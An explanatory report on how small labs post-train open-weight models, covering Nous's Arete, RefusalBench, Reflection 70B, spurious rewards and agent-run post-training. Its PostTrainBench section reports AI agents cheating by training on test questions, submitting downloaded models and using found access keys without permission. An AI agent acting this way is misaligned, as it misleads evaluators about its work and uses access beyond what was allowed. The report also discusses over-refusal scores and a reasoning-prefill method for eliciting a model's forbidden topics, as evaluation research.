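- 3 if it states more facts than it misses
- 2 if it states as many as it misses
- 1 if it states at least one but misses more
- 0 if it states none or contradicts any

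An answer that states three facts and denies a fourth therefore scores 0.

The judge gives a separate propaganda score. An answer gets 1 if it states the facts but also defends the Chinese state's conduct or presents the official account as equally valid, and 2 if the official account replaces the facts. The judge must quote the offending phrase. An answer can describe the Communist Party's position without penalty if it doesn't adopt it. Nous reports the percentage of answers that score 1 or 2.

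To develop the judge's instructions, Nous graded answers to 25 prompts by hand and revised the instructions three times where Grok disagreed with its grades. The main change was to accept a fact stated in different words. Twenty-five prompts is a small sample for checking a judge that assesses seven subjects.

### Training on Inkling's answers

The teacher was Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. Razzaq (2026), writing about the release for the news site MarkTechPost, explains that Nous wanted an open teacher to avoid closed providers' limits on distillation. Nous rejected Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra because of that model's mixed record on China.

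Nous collected answers from both Inkling and Qwen to 34,878 prompts, then trained Qwen on the 29,236 accepted Inkling answers. Training made two passes through these answers, for a total of about 52.8 million tokens. Nous used only supervised fine-tuning and updated all of the language model's weights.

This is about a thousandth of the text Nous used to train Hermes 4. At the speed of the 70-billion-parameter Hermes run, training on it would take about 12 B200 processor-hours and cost around $50 at an assumed $4 an hour. Qwen is smaller, which would lower the cost, but Nous didn't pack its sequences this time, which would raise it. Either way, the computing would have been very cheap, and preparing the prompts and checking the answers probably took far more effort.

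### What changed

The share of answers scored as propaganda fell from 22% (about 177 answers) to 0.9% (seven). The average fact score rose from 2.32 to 2.98.

| Model | Fact score (0–5) | Propaganda (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling (teacher) | 3.96 | 0.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3.65 | 0.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.22 | 0.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.02 | 0.5 |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9 |
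| Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.39 | 16 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22 |

These scores are averages of five runs. Nous ran Arete and Qwen at temperature 0, which makes answers as predictable as possible, and the other models at 0.6. At 0.6, Arete scored 2.88 on facts and Qwen scored 2.24. Arete's gain over Qwen was almost the same as at 0, but Arete was further behind Muse Glimmer. Arete and Qwen also answered without reasoning first. With reasoning turned on, Arete scored 3.07 on facts and 0.6% on propaganda in the first two of five planned runs.

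The largest change was on freedom of expression, where Razzaq reports that propaganda fell from 60% to 1% and the fact score rose from 0.89 to 2.44. The training doesn't seem to have damaged Qwen's other abilities. Its score on Nous's own Hermes Bench fell slightly, from 65.77% to 65.60%. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 67% to 70%, but Nous doesn't attribute the gain to the training.

The two scores measure different things, and a model can evidently do well on one and poorly on the other. GLM 5.3 scored higher on facts than Arete but adopted the government's official position in 15% of its answers. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored much lower on facts but almost never adopted that position.

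Arete's average fact score also combines many good answers with many zeros. No single answer can score 3, because no prompt has more than four required facts. Razzaq reports that the number of zeros fell from 359 to 216. Without the zeros, Qwen's answers averaged about 4.2 and Arete's about 4.1, so the whole improvement came from fewer zeros rather than from more detail in answers that were already good.

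Only about seven of Arete's answers counted as propaganda, so at least 209 of its 216 zeros had some other cause. The model may have lacked the facts or contradicted one by mistake. Training on Inkling's answers can change which account Qwen gives, but a few tens of millions of tokens won't transfer all of Inkling's knowledge.

### How far the result can be trusted

Nous wrote the test, the training prompts and the judge's instructions, and chose the judge and the teacher. It removed training prompts that overlapped with the test, but the two sets still cover similar subjects. The result is good evidence that Nous changed the behaviour it targeted, but weaker evidence about other kinds of political questions.

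Using several judges would help. *Model Audit* compares how favourably models describe governments in different languages. It uses six judges, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and shows them the answers in random order. Nous Research has published its prompts, judge instructions and scoring scripts, so anyone could repeat its test with a similar panel, but nobody seems to have published a replication yet.

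The propaganda score also detects bias in only one direction. If Arete exaggerated the Chinese government's misconduct or repeated an American government talking point, it would still get a perfect 0. As PyTorchKR notes, Nous promises "Western values" in its title, but the test measures only whether a model states certain facts and adopts China's official position. A broader test would include questions about things Western governments want to hide.

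All the training and test prompts were in English, which is a serious gap. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) tested models for the evaluation company Vals AI on hundreds of questions in English, Russian, Spanish and two forms of written Chinese. Most models gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese, and the difference between languages was much larger in Chinese models than in American ones. Arete may therefore behave well in English but still give Qwen's old answers in Chinese.

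Ozerov tested other Qwen fine-tunes a month before Arete came out. Some leaned less towards China than the original, but the old lean could "still creep out". Answers also changed when the context suggested that a US company was using the model, or when Ozerov allowed only "yes" or "no". In some ordinary tasks that didn't ask for a political opinion, models, including an OpenAI image model, used official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. A test made up of direct political questions, like Nous's, would miss this.

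Other tests give very different figures for how common the problem is. In a test of 967 topics by the German company Aleph Alpha, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report. CEIAS, a think tank, describes a study in which Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of 145 sensitive questions, while Western ones refused at most 3%. Ozerov found that recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refuse and more often endorse the official position. The studies used different models, questions and definitions, so Nous's 22% is best used for comparing models on Nous's test.

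### Perplexity's R1 1776

Nous wasn't the first to try this. Willison (2024) describes informal tests in which some of Eric Hartford's Dolphin fine-tunes of Alibaba's Qwen 2 seemed largely free of the original model's censorship. In 2025 the search company Perplexity did something similar with a much larger model, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1. It called the result R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

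Perplexity was mainly concerned that R1 evaded questions. In an example on Ollama, a site for downloading models, someone asks how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. Instead of an answer, R1 outputs the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. According to The Decoder, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 prompts in several languages that had triggered censored answers. It then needed accurate, well-reasoned answers to train on, but it hasn't said exactly where it got them.

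Perplexity's *R1 1776* model card describes a multilingual test with more than 1,000 examples, which people and language models judged. Perplexity says the new model was uncensored and reasoned as well as R1. The test improved on Nous's by covering several languages and using human judges. But Nous has published its training data, and outsiders can check whether Inkling's answers were accurate.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) independently tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. They had the model help find its own forbidden topics rather than starting with a fixed list of questions. They wrote the beginning of its reasoning as if it had started listing subjects it must avoid, and the model continued the list. For each new topic, the model wrote six requests and then tried to answer them. If it refused at least half the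 time, the researchers counted the topic as forbidden and used it to look for more.

The model refused none of the politically sensitive topics at 16 bits per weight, but at eight bits it refused ten groups of them, including human rights, Taiwan and the COVID-19 pandemic. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the eight-bit version gave no reasoning and replied that it couldn't answer, while the 16-bit version described the protests and the crackdown. Perplexity had tested the 16-bit version but was serving the eight-bit one to paying customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

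Rager and colleagues don't establish why quantization had this effect. One possibility is that fine-tuning changed many weights only slightly, and rounding undid some of those changes. Quantization may not affect every model this way, but the possibility matters for Arete because the full model is too large for an ordinary graphics card. Most people at home would use something like the 17-gigabyte copy that Razzaq mentions, and Arete's published scores may not apply to that copy.

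### "Neutral alignment" in Hermes

Teknium and colleagues describe Hermes 4 as "neutrally-aligned", a phrase Nous Research had also used for Hermes 3, but they don't define it formally. Nous's announcement of Hermes 4 also calls its models "user-aligned" and "unencumbered by censorship", which makes the meaning clearer. The model should generally follow its user's instructions without adding its maker's views on whether the request is acceptable.

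Teknium and colleagues report that when a prompt was clearly fictional, models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often added reminders that they were AI systems, while Hermes usually just played the character. Hermes was also unusually sensitive to the label that marks the model's turn in a conversation. When the researchers changed it from "assistant" to "me" and added suitable instructions, Hermes often spoke more like an equal than a helper. These observations come from selected conversations, so they don't show how often Hermes behaves this way.

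To measure refusals, Nous wrote RefusalBench, a set of 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether each answer is a refusal, and each score is the average of five runs. A model gains points by answering, except in three categories where it gains points by refusing: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

| Model | RefusalBench score |
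|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.38 |
| GPT-5 | 11.34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.79 |

Post-training evidently makes a large difference, since Hermes 4 405B scored more than twice as high as Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 405B, which shares its pre-training. Reasoning made Hermes more willing to answer, especially the 14-billion-parameter version, which scored 39.9 without it and 74.3 with it. The difference between Hermes and Grok 4 is less certain because, with only 166 prompts, a score near 57 has a standard error of almost four points.

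Nous chose requests that leading models tend to refuse. Most people rarely make such requests, so GPT-5's score doesn't mean that it refuses 89% of what people ask. The score also counts answering as success in most categories but refusing as success in the three reversed ones, so two models with the same score could behave quite differently on those three. If the prompts were spread evenly across the categories, a model that answered everything would score about 91 and one that refused everything would score about 9.

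A higher score mainly shows that a model is more willing to answer requests of this kind. The judge checks for refusals, so a confident but wrong answer counts the same as a useful one. The score also can't show whether a refusal was a mistake. Refusing to write a violent scene for a novel and refusing to help someone steal an identity would both lower it, if the test contained both. Determining how much harm follows when a model loses its safeguards requires separate evidence.

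RefusalBench doesn't measure neutrality. Nous decided that Hermes should refuse to help with human trafficking, a sensible choice but still a moral one. "Neutral alignment" means deferring to the user in most cases, with exceptions that Nous has chosen.

### Who should choose a model's values

The simplest argument for models like Hermes is that people should control the tools they use. A novelist may need help writing a convincing murderer, and a historian may want a model to argue like a 1930s fascist. A company can't foresee every legitimate use of its model, so its rules will sometimes block one. Someone who runs the model on their own computer may also reasonably feel that the company shouldn't supervise how they use it.

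The main objection is that a model's answers can affect people other than its user. A man who asks for help finding a former partner who has moved away can accept risks to himself, but he can't consent to risks on her behalf. A refusal gives her some protection. Supporters of user control can reply that stalking is already illegal and that anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, so built-in refusals would mostly inconvenience honest people. But most people never retrain a model, and many wouldn't know how. When a lab publishes a version that refuses less, they can use it without doing any training themselves.

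Another answer is to put the safeguards around the model instead of inside it. A company can filter requests and replies, check users' ages, and set different rules for a children's game and a medical service. This is often better than training one set of refusals into the weights, because the company knows who its users are. But these safeguards work only if whoever runs the model chooses to add them, and a person who downloads Hermes can use it without any filter. A service can also combine outside filters with built-in refusals.

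Nous's argument for Arete is about variety, and there is some evidence that popular models share leanings. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites research finding that general-purpose English models lean towards the US Democratic Party, and that five turns of conversation could shift undecided voters' preferences by nearly four percentage points. QOSHE's *The 3 AI Problem* (2025) mentions a study in which GPT's answers to a survey of values resembled those of English-speaking Protestant countries and differed from common opinions in the Philippines and Nigeria. If a few companies make the models that everyone consults, their shared assumptions could spread widely.

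Arete is an odd example of variety, however. Nous trained a Chinese model to imitate an American one, and Arete's propaganda score is now close to those of Inkling, Mistral and Gemma, so it narrows the range of available models on these subjects. Nous could fairly reply that repeating a government's false account of events isn't a kind of diversity worth keeping, but that is a defence of correcting facts, and a good one, rather than an argument for variety.

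The argument for plural values also applies to people whose aims are very different from Nous's. China Media Project (2026) quotes a journalism professor at Fudan University who wanted generative AI to offer an alternative to "Western-centrism". Nous partly accepts this, saying that labs should keep making models that match their own values and thanking Alibaba for the model it started from. But the method that removed one government's account could just as easily add another's, for almost no computing cost.

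Critics of "neutral alignment" argue that no training is neutral, because someone must decide which examples to include, which sources to trust and what counts as a good answer. Even if a developer has no political aims, its model inherits the balance of views in its training text. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* in which researchers looked for material from Chinese state-coordinated media in AI training data. Several Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from this material at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. When the researchers trained Llama 2 13B further on such text, its answers about Chinese political institutions became more positive.

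A defender can argue that some models are fairer than others even if perfect neutrality is impossible. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude scored 94% on the company's own test of political even-handedness. Arete's two scores usefully distinguish stating what happened from endorsing what a government did, since people with very different politics can often agree on what happened. But both tests depend on which questions their makers chose, and a developer that grades itself has an interest in the result.

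Publishing the training data, as Nous did for Arete, at least lets people see which choices a lab made, but few will look. Someone who downloads a 27-billion-parameter model probably wants one that writes good code and fits on their graphics card, and accepts whatever political leanings come with it.

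## What the labs publish and whether their results hold up

Someone deciding whether to use a small lab's model usually has little more than a model card and scores the lab produced itself. Some labs publish enough for outsiders to check those scores, while others publish almost nothing besides the weights.

### What comes with a release

Hermes 4 is one of the more open releases. Nous Research published the weights, a technical report, its modified training software and the Atropos tasks it used to check answers. It also published every answer the models gave in its tests, so a reader who doubts a score can see which questions Hermes got wrong and whether the grading software misread any answers.

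However, Teknium and colleagues don't link to most of Hermes 4's training data. They link to the Hermes 3 dataset, much of which they reused, but it makes up at most about 2% of the training text. Their only safety-related test is RefusalBench, which mostly rewards a model for answering.

Earlier volunteer projects sometimes released more of their data. Open Assistant published its conversations and the volunteers' ratings. In February 2024 Teknium released the full fine-tuning data behind the OpenHermes models. Willison (2024) describes the data as a two-gigabyte file of more than a million examples from various sources.

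A lab can disclose more about one model than about another. In February 2025, Nous released a preview of DeepHermes, a reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 8B. As of August 2025, the model's entry in the OSAI Index, an academic index that tracks 14 aspects of a model's openness, linked to the weights and the model card but not to a paper or training code. The entry described the post-training data only as a "mix of synthetic data".

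Lone developers rarely write technical reports, but even a short model card can be informative. beyoru's card for *Nous-Preview* describes a 35-billion-parameter model post-trained with reinforcement learning on business tasks, and gives results on 60 tasks from a test called AutomationBench. Despite its name, the model isn't from Nous Research.

| Model | Partial credit (%) | Fully solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
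| Ornith-1.0-35B (starting model) | 28.9 | 6.7 |
| Nous-Preview | 37.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34 | 10 |

These percentages correspond to four of the 60 tasks solved by the starting model, five by Nous-Preview and six by Qwen. beyoru writes that Nous-Preview surpasses Qwen, but this is true only for partial credit. beyoru also warns that a difference of one or two solved tasks is within the noise. According to the card, training covered only about half of the planned schedule, for lack of computing power, and accuracy fell on some private tests. The card doesn't identify the training tasks or report any safety tests. Readers can still see how much the model changed, which they can't do with BTL-3.

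### Publishing before peer review

Small labs usually post their weights on Hugging Face and any paper on arXiv, and announce both on X. ArXiv does not peer-review the papers it hosts. Some labs announce their work before the paper is out. Nous, for example, introduced DisTrO in August 2024 with a preliminary report on GitHub and a post on X. The paper on DeMo, the method behind DisTrO, came out later that year.

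Labs that skip peer review probably do so mainly for speed. Review often takes months, and by then a better starting model may be available. A lab also doesn't need a journal's approval to attract users or investors, who can try the model themselves. Volunteers can get through peer review if they want to, as Open Assistant did with its paper at NeurIPS, a leading peer-reviewed machine learning conference.

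Users do some of the checking that reviewers would otherwise do. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classified 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face. Some users had trouble reproducing published benchmark results, but only 12 threads concerned benchmarks, compared with 137 on access and licensing and 72 on documentation and example code. Most of these models came from large organisations. A fine-tune like Nous-Preview, which had 59 downloads in a month, is likely to get far less scrutiny.

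### What model cards leave out

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected the public information on 1.86 million Hugging Face models. About 67% had a model card, and the median card was about 240 words long. On average, derivatives had cards about half as long as those of the models they came from. Around 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

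Laufer and colleagues found the automatic text in fine-tunes and adapters, not in quantized copies or merges, probably because some training software writes a draft card. A short card can be enough for a quantized copy, since it can reasonably refer readers to the original card. A fine-tune has new training data and new behaviour, so it needs its own explanation. The software can fill in settings like the learning rate, but the developer has to explain where the examples came from and what the model does badly.

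Training data is often the largest gap in what the labs publish. The most common dataset name in these models' tags is "imagefolder", which is a tool for loading pictures from a folder, not a dataset. Mozilla's review of notable open releases found that well-known developers don't do much better.

### The Reflection 70B case

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the AI writing start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B that was supposed to notice and correct mistakes in its own reasoning. Davison, in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*, quotes his claim that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested" and "clobbers" the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The training data came from a start-up called Glaive. The Decoder (2024) reported that Shumer's company had used a program to check for overlap with the test questions, and that a 405B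 version would follow within a week.

Outsiders who downloaded the weights couldn't reproduce the results. Enigrand reposted an account by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, in *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*. Artificial Analysis had found that the first public weights performed worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. It then got access to a private version over the internet, which did much better but still fell short of the original claims, and the company couldn't verify which model it was testing. It later tested another public upload, which also performed poorly.

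VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* reports that users suspected Reflection was a "wrapper" that passed questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also reports that Shumer had invested in Glaive.

Shumer apologised five days after the announcement, writing "I got ahead of myself." Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, later published an explanation and some of the model's files. According to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post mortem report*, Chaudhary could reproduce some of the strange behaviour but denied using Claude. He said the private version ran on Glaive's computers and that Shumer had no access to its code. By October, Shumer had admitted that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported", according to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised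 performance* (2024).

The episode shows why public weights matter. Outsiders used them to find within a few days that the model didn't perform as claimed. With only the private version, they would have seen fairly good scores from a model they couldn't identify. The check for overlapping test questions didn't help because the published weights never reached the claimed scores. The episode doesn't establish whether anyone meant to deceive.

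### Hermes 4 and its competitors

Accurate scores can also give a poor idea of what a lab has achieved. The most useful comparison is between the lab's model and the assistant that the base model's maker built from the same base. Teknium and colleagues report a full comparison of this kind only for the 14-billion-parameter Hermes 4, which they compare with Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. The table shows some of their results with reasoning turned on.

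| Test | Hermes 4 14B | Qwen3 14B | Hermes 4 405B | Cogito 405B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'25 (mathematics) | 46.8 | 68.5 | 78.1 | 32.7 | 83.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 60.2 | 62.0 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.5 | 61.2 | 61.4 | 40.9 | 71.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.1 | 84.7 | 87.2 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 74.8 | 91.6 | 81.5 | 91.6 | 90.0 |
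| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.8 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 63.8 | 72.6 |
| EQBench3 (emotional understanding) | 77.2 | 74.8 | 85.5 | 67.2 | 86.5 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 61.6 | 66.6 | 79.3 | 67.4 | 80.3 |

Hermes 4 14B scored lower than Qwen on 15 of the 18 tests in the full comparison. The exceptions were MuSR, EQBench3 and RefusalBench, where Hermes refused less. Alibaba's own version was the better choice for someone who wanted the most capable model of this size.

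The larger Hermes models started from Llama 3.1, but Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1 appears only in the RefusalBench results. Meta's version doesn't write out long reasoning before answering, so Hermes would probably have beaten it comfortably in mathematics, but readers can't tell by how much or whether Hermes got worse at anything.

Cogito 405B is a partial substitute because the start-up Deep Cogito also built it from Llama 3.1 405B. Hermes scored much higher than Cogito in mathematics and programming but lower on general knowledge and following instructions. With reasoning turned off, Hermes's MMLU score dropped from 87.2 to 73.6, while Cogito's hardly changed. Hermes was trained mostly on reasoning examples, which may explain the drop.

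DeepSeek's R1, which supplied some of the training examples for Hermes, beat Hermes 4 405B on 15 of the 18 tests. R1 could write up to about 164,000 tokens, compared with 41,000 or fewer for Hermes, which may have helped R1 on the hardest problems. Hermes did better against Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, beating it on both AIME math exams but not in programming.

Most of these figures come from Nous, although Sam Paech independently verified the 405B's results on the writing and emotional understanding tests, which he maintains. Hermes 4 was evidently a strong model, but the results don't show that Nous was better at post-training than the large companies. INTELLECT-3 is stronger evidence that a smaller company can sometimes be better at it, because it outscored Z.ai's own version of the same base model in mathematics and programming.

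### How much a score can vary

A lead of a few points can easily be luck. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, its score on a single attempt at the exam has a standard error of about nine points. Teknium and colleagues had the models attempt each AIME problem 64 times and averaged the results. This removes most of the luck in individual answers, but a different model could still score higher on another set of 30 problems. Hermes 4 14B trailed Qwen by about 22 points on both the 2024 and 2025 exams, which is hard to explain by chance.

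*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that scores on mathematics tests depend on the random seed, the wording of the prompt, and the hardware and software that run the model. When the researchers retested recent models under the same conditions, the gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller than developers had reported. Gains from supervised fine-tuning held up better.

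Grading programs can also make mistakes. Nous checked how a popular testing program picked out models' answers on GPQA and found that it disagreed with GPT-4o's grading 7.3% of the time. By comparison, Hermes 4 14B and Qwen3 14B differ by less than two points on that test.

Reinforcement learning can make this problem worse. *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument* points out that many open projects use the same function to find the model's answer, reward it during training and calculate the final score. If that function accepts only boxed answers, a model that already solves the problems can raise its score just by learning to box its answers. In one small experiment, rewarding only the correct format raised the share of well-formatted answers from 43.8% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%.

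Formatting can account for a large part of an apparent gain. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested four small base models on seven benchmarks. Without any training, the models averaged 7.5% when they had to answer in a chat format without examples, and 18.1% when the prompt dropped the chat format and included a few examples. A lab that fine-tuned these models from 7.5% to 18% could claim to have more than doubled their performance, when it might have taught them little except how to present an answer.

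### Gains from random rewards

In 2025 Shao and colleagues reported that models such as Qwen2.5-Math became substantially more accurate after reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random or wrong, according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). A lab could therefore build a faulty verifier, see its model's score rise and conclude that the verifier worked.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested three such rewards. The first gave any answer a point with 50% probability. The second gave points only for wrong answers, and the third only for matching a wrong answer the model had often produced. The researchers concluded that Qwen had probably seen some of the test questions in pre-training, so almost any further training could bring out answers it had memorised. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

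Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. With random rewards, right and wrong answers have the same average advantage, zero, so training shouldn't consistently favour either. But the software also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, often to about 20% of its current value. A token at 10% can then rise only to 12%, while one at 90% can rise to 100% because its limit would be 108%. Because the limit restricts unlikely tokens more, random rewards can make the model even more likely to write what it already tended to write, which raises its score if its usual answer is right.

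*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) supports this kind of explanation, finding that random rewards mainly affect how varied the model's answers are. The paper argues that memorisation didn't cause its results, because none of its training datasets are on Alibaba's list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That is reasonable evidence, but Qwen could have been trained on other web pages containing the same problems. The paper also warns that making a model more confident can lock in a poor method, so greater confidence can't replace accurate rewards.

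*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, from January 2026, identified layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers. For this analysis, the researchers treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model may have actually learned to solve some of these questions, so the result depends partly on the assumption that they were leaked.

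These findings matter to small labs because many of them start from Qwen, although newer versions may not behave like Qwen2.5-Math. A lab can check its own result by repeating the training with random rewards, repeating it on another company's model, or testing the trained model on problems written after the base model came out. The first two checks require a second training run, and a developer who could afford only half of the first run is unlikely to pay for another.

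### AI agents that post-train models

AI agents can now do some of this work without a person choosing the data or the training method. Rank and colleagues built PostTrainBench to measure how well they do it. The benchmark pairs each of four base models, which have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with each of seven tests, making 28 tasks. In each task, an agent has internet access and ten hours on a single H100 processor to improve the model's score on the test. It gets no training data or starting code.

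In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at HumanEval, a programming test on which Gemma initially scored zero. Claude found a public dataset and wrote a filter to remove examples that resembled the test. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, was 38% complete when it ran out of time after nearly six hours. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing file, and Gemma scored 28.7%. A final run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. Using Claude cost $4.62, and renting the processor would have cost up to $30.

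The overall score is an average that weights each test in proportion to 1/(s₁ − s₀), where s₀ is the base models' average score and s₁ is the average score of their makers' own assistant versions. Tests on which the makers achieved smaller gains therefore count for more, and AIME has about three times the weight of BFCL, a test of calling outside tools.

| Models tested | Score |
|---|---|
| Base models, with no training | 7.5 |
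| Trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Trained by RSI-Dojo-35B-A3B | 30.0 |
| Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| Trained by TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0 |
| The makers' own assistant versions | 51.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 led with 23.2 when Rank and colleagues published their results in March 2026. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese universities and institutes, had reached 39.0. The organisers tightened the rules against cheating between those dates, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. *TrainExplorer* also leaves out newer models such as Claude Fable 5, so today's best agents may score higher.

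Part of the improvement comes from better organisation. An ordinary agent often chooses a familiar method at the start and then only adjusts it, or changes several things at once and can't tell which one helped. Arcee had the second problem with Trinity because it made six changes together. TrainExplorer first searches summaries of more than 300 papers for methods, then changes one part of the data or training at a time and compares the results.

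When both used GLM-5.2, TrainExplorer scored 7.3 points higher than Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent. Its 2.8-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain, because Rank and colleagues found that an agent's overall score typically varied by one to four points between runs.

In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight model to do post-training itself. They turned research papers and existing tests into 281 practice tasks, had stronger models work on them, and kept 324 sessions that avoided common mistakes and improved the target model. Training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on these sessions raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above the 27.8 they measured for GPT-5.5. These scores aren't fully comparable with official results because they used a less powerful processor than the official one but had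 downloaded useful datasets in advance.

The agents make mistakes that human labs also make. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 often trained small adapters on a few hundred examples and neglected the token that ends an answer, so its models' answers were far too long. Of its 586 attempts, 19% improved on earlier results, compared with 49% of 202 attempts by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's model also used a larger model as a teacher in ten of its 28 tasks, which the rules allow.

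Rank and colleagues caught some agents cheating by training on test questions, submitting assistant models they had downloaded, and using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. On PostTrainBench, a language model checks runs for contaminated data and substituted models, and any run it flags gets the untrained model's score. Nobody routinely checks fine-tunes on Hugging Face this way.

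Agents can already beat professional teams on some narrow tasks. In March, one trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's own assistant version scored 67%. But Google trained its version to do many things, while the agent trained only for that test. The makers' score of 51.1 comes from four assistants, each tested on all seven benchmarks, while an agent's score comes from 28 specialised models, so comparing these scores understates the remaining gap in general post-training. The agents also trained only models of up to four billion parameters, while many small labs use 27-billion-parameter models.

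A lone developer can spend about $35 to have an agent produce a small model that is good at one measurable task. People who might have downloaded that model can do the same, so publishing narrow fine-tunes will probably become less worthwhile. Agents need a way to measure improvement, so they are less of a threat to work that is hard to score, such as making a fictional character convincing or deciding which requests a model should refuse.

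## How modified models are copied and redistributed

People can now download many versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. DavidAU's fine-tune, Cold Fusion, has a separate page for quantized copies. Unsloth converted Alibaba's original to a smaller format without retraining it. An account called runanywhere then published a version for Hexagon, a type of Qualcomm chip found in phones. That version's Hugging Face tags list Unsloth's copy as the parent, so a reader has to follow another link to reach Alibaba's original.

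### Information lost at each step

The first gap is in the original release, because Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights without the training text. This practice has become more common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with publicly available training data made up 79% of downloads up to 2022 and about 40% in 2025.

Once DavidAU had changed the weights, Alibaba's test results no longer described the model. Comparing the two sets of weights would show which numbers had changed, but not the training examples that changed them. Unless a developer publishes those examples, no one who later copies or modifies the model can recover them.

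Quantization rounds a model's weights, and nobody can restore the original values from the smaller file. People who convert models also tend to rely on the original model card, whose scores usually come from the 16-bit version.

Most people run the quantized file in a program such as llama.cpp, LM Studio, Ollama or Jan, all of which Hugging Face offers as search filters. These programs may show only a short model name, so users can easily forget which quantized file they chose.

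A hosting company could also load Cold Fusion on its own servers and sell access to it. Its customers would see only the model's answers, so they couldn't check its weights or precision. Perplexity's customers couldn't check these for the eight-bit R1 1776 either.

### The arithmetic of quantization

A model file's size in gigabytes is roughly its parameter count in billions times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A 27-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 27 at eight and 13.5 at four.

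Four bits can represent only 16 values, which isn't enough to cover a whole model well. Quantization programs therefore divide the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scale. Suppose the weight furthest from zero in a block of 32 is −0.08. The program can divide the range from −0.08 to 0.07 into steps of 0.01 and store each weight as a whole number of steps. A weight of 0.034 becomes three steps, or 0.03.

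This rounding can erase a small change from fine-tuning. If training moves a weight from 0.031 to 0.033, both values round to 0.03 and the change is lost. If it moves a weight from 0.034 to 0.036, the stored value goes from 0.03 to 0.04, five times the real change. Eight bits allow 256 values and much finer steps, which preserves more of the fine-tuning, though R1 1776 shows that a model's behaviour can still change.

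A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which brings the 27-billion-parameter model to 15.2 gigabytes. Many "four-bit" files also keep some of the more sensitive weights at higher precision. The 17-gigabyte copy of Arete averages about five bits per weight.

Running the model takes more memory than storing it, because the program keeps intermediate results for every token in the conversation. A model with 64 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer at 16 bits needs about 0.26 megabytes per token. A conversation of 32,000 tokens would add 8.4 gigabytes, bringing the total to 23.6 gigabytes, which barely fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

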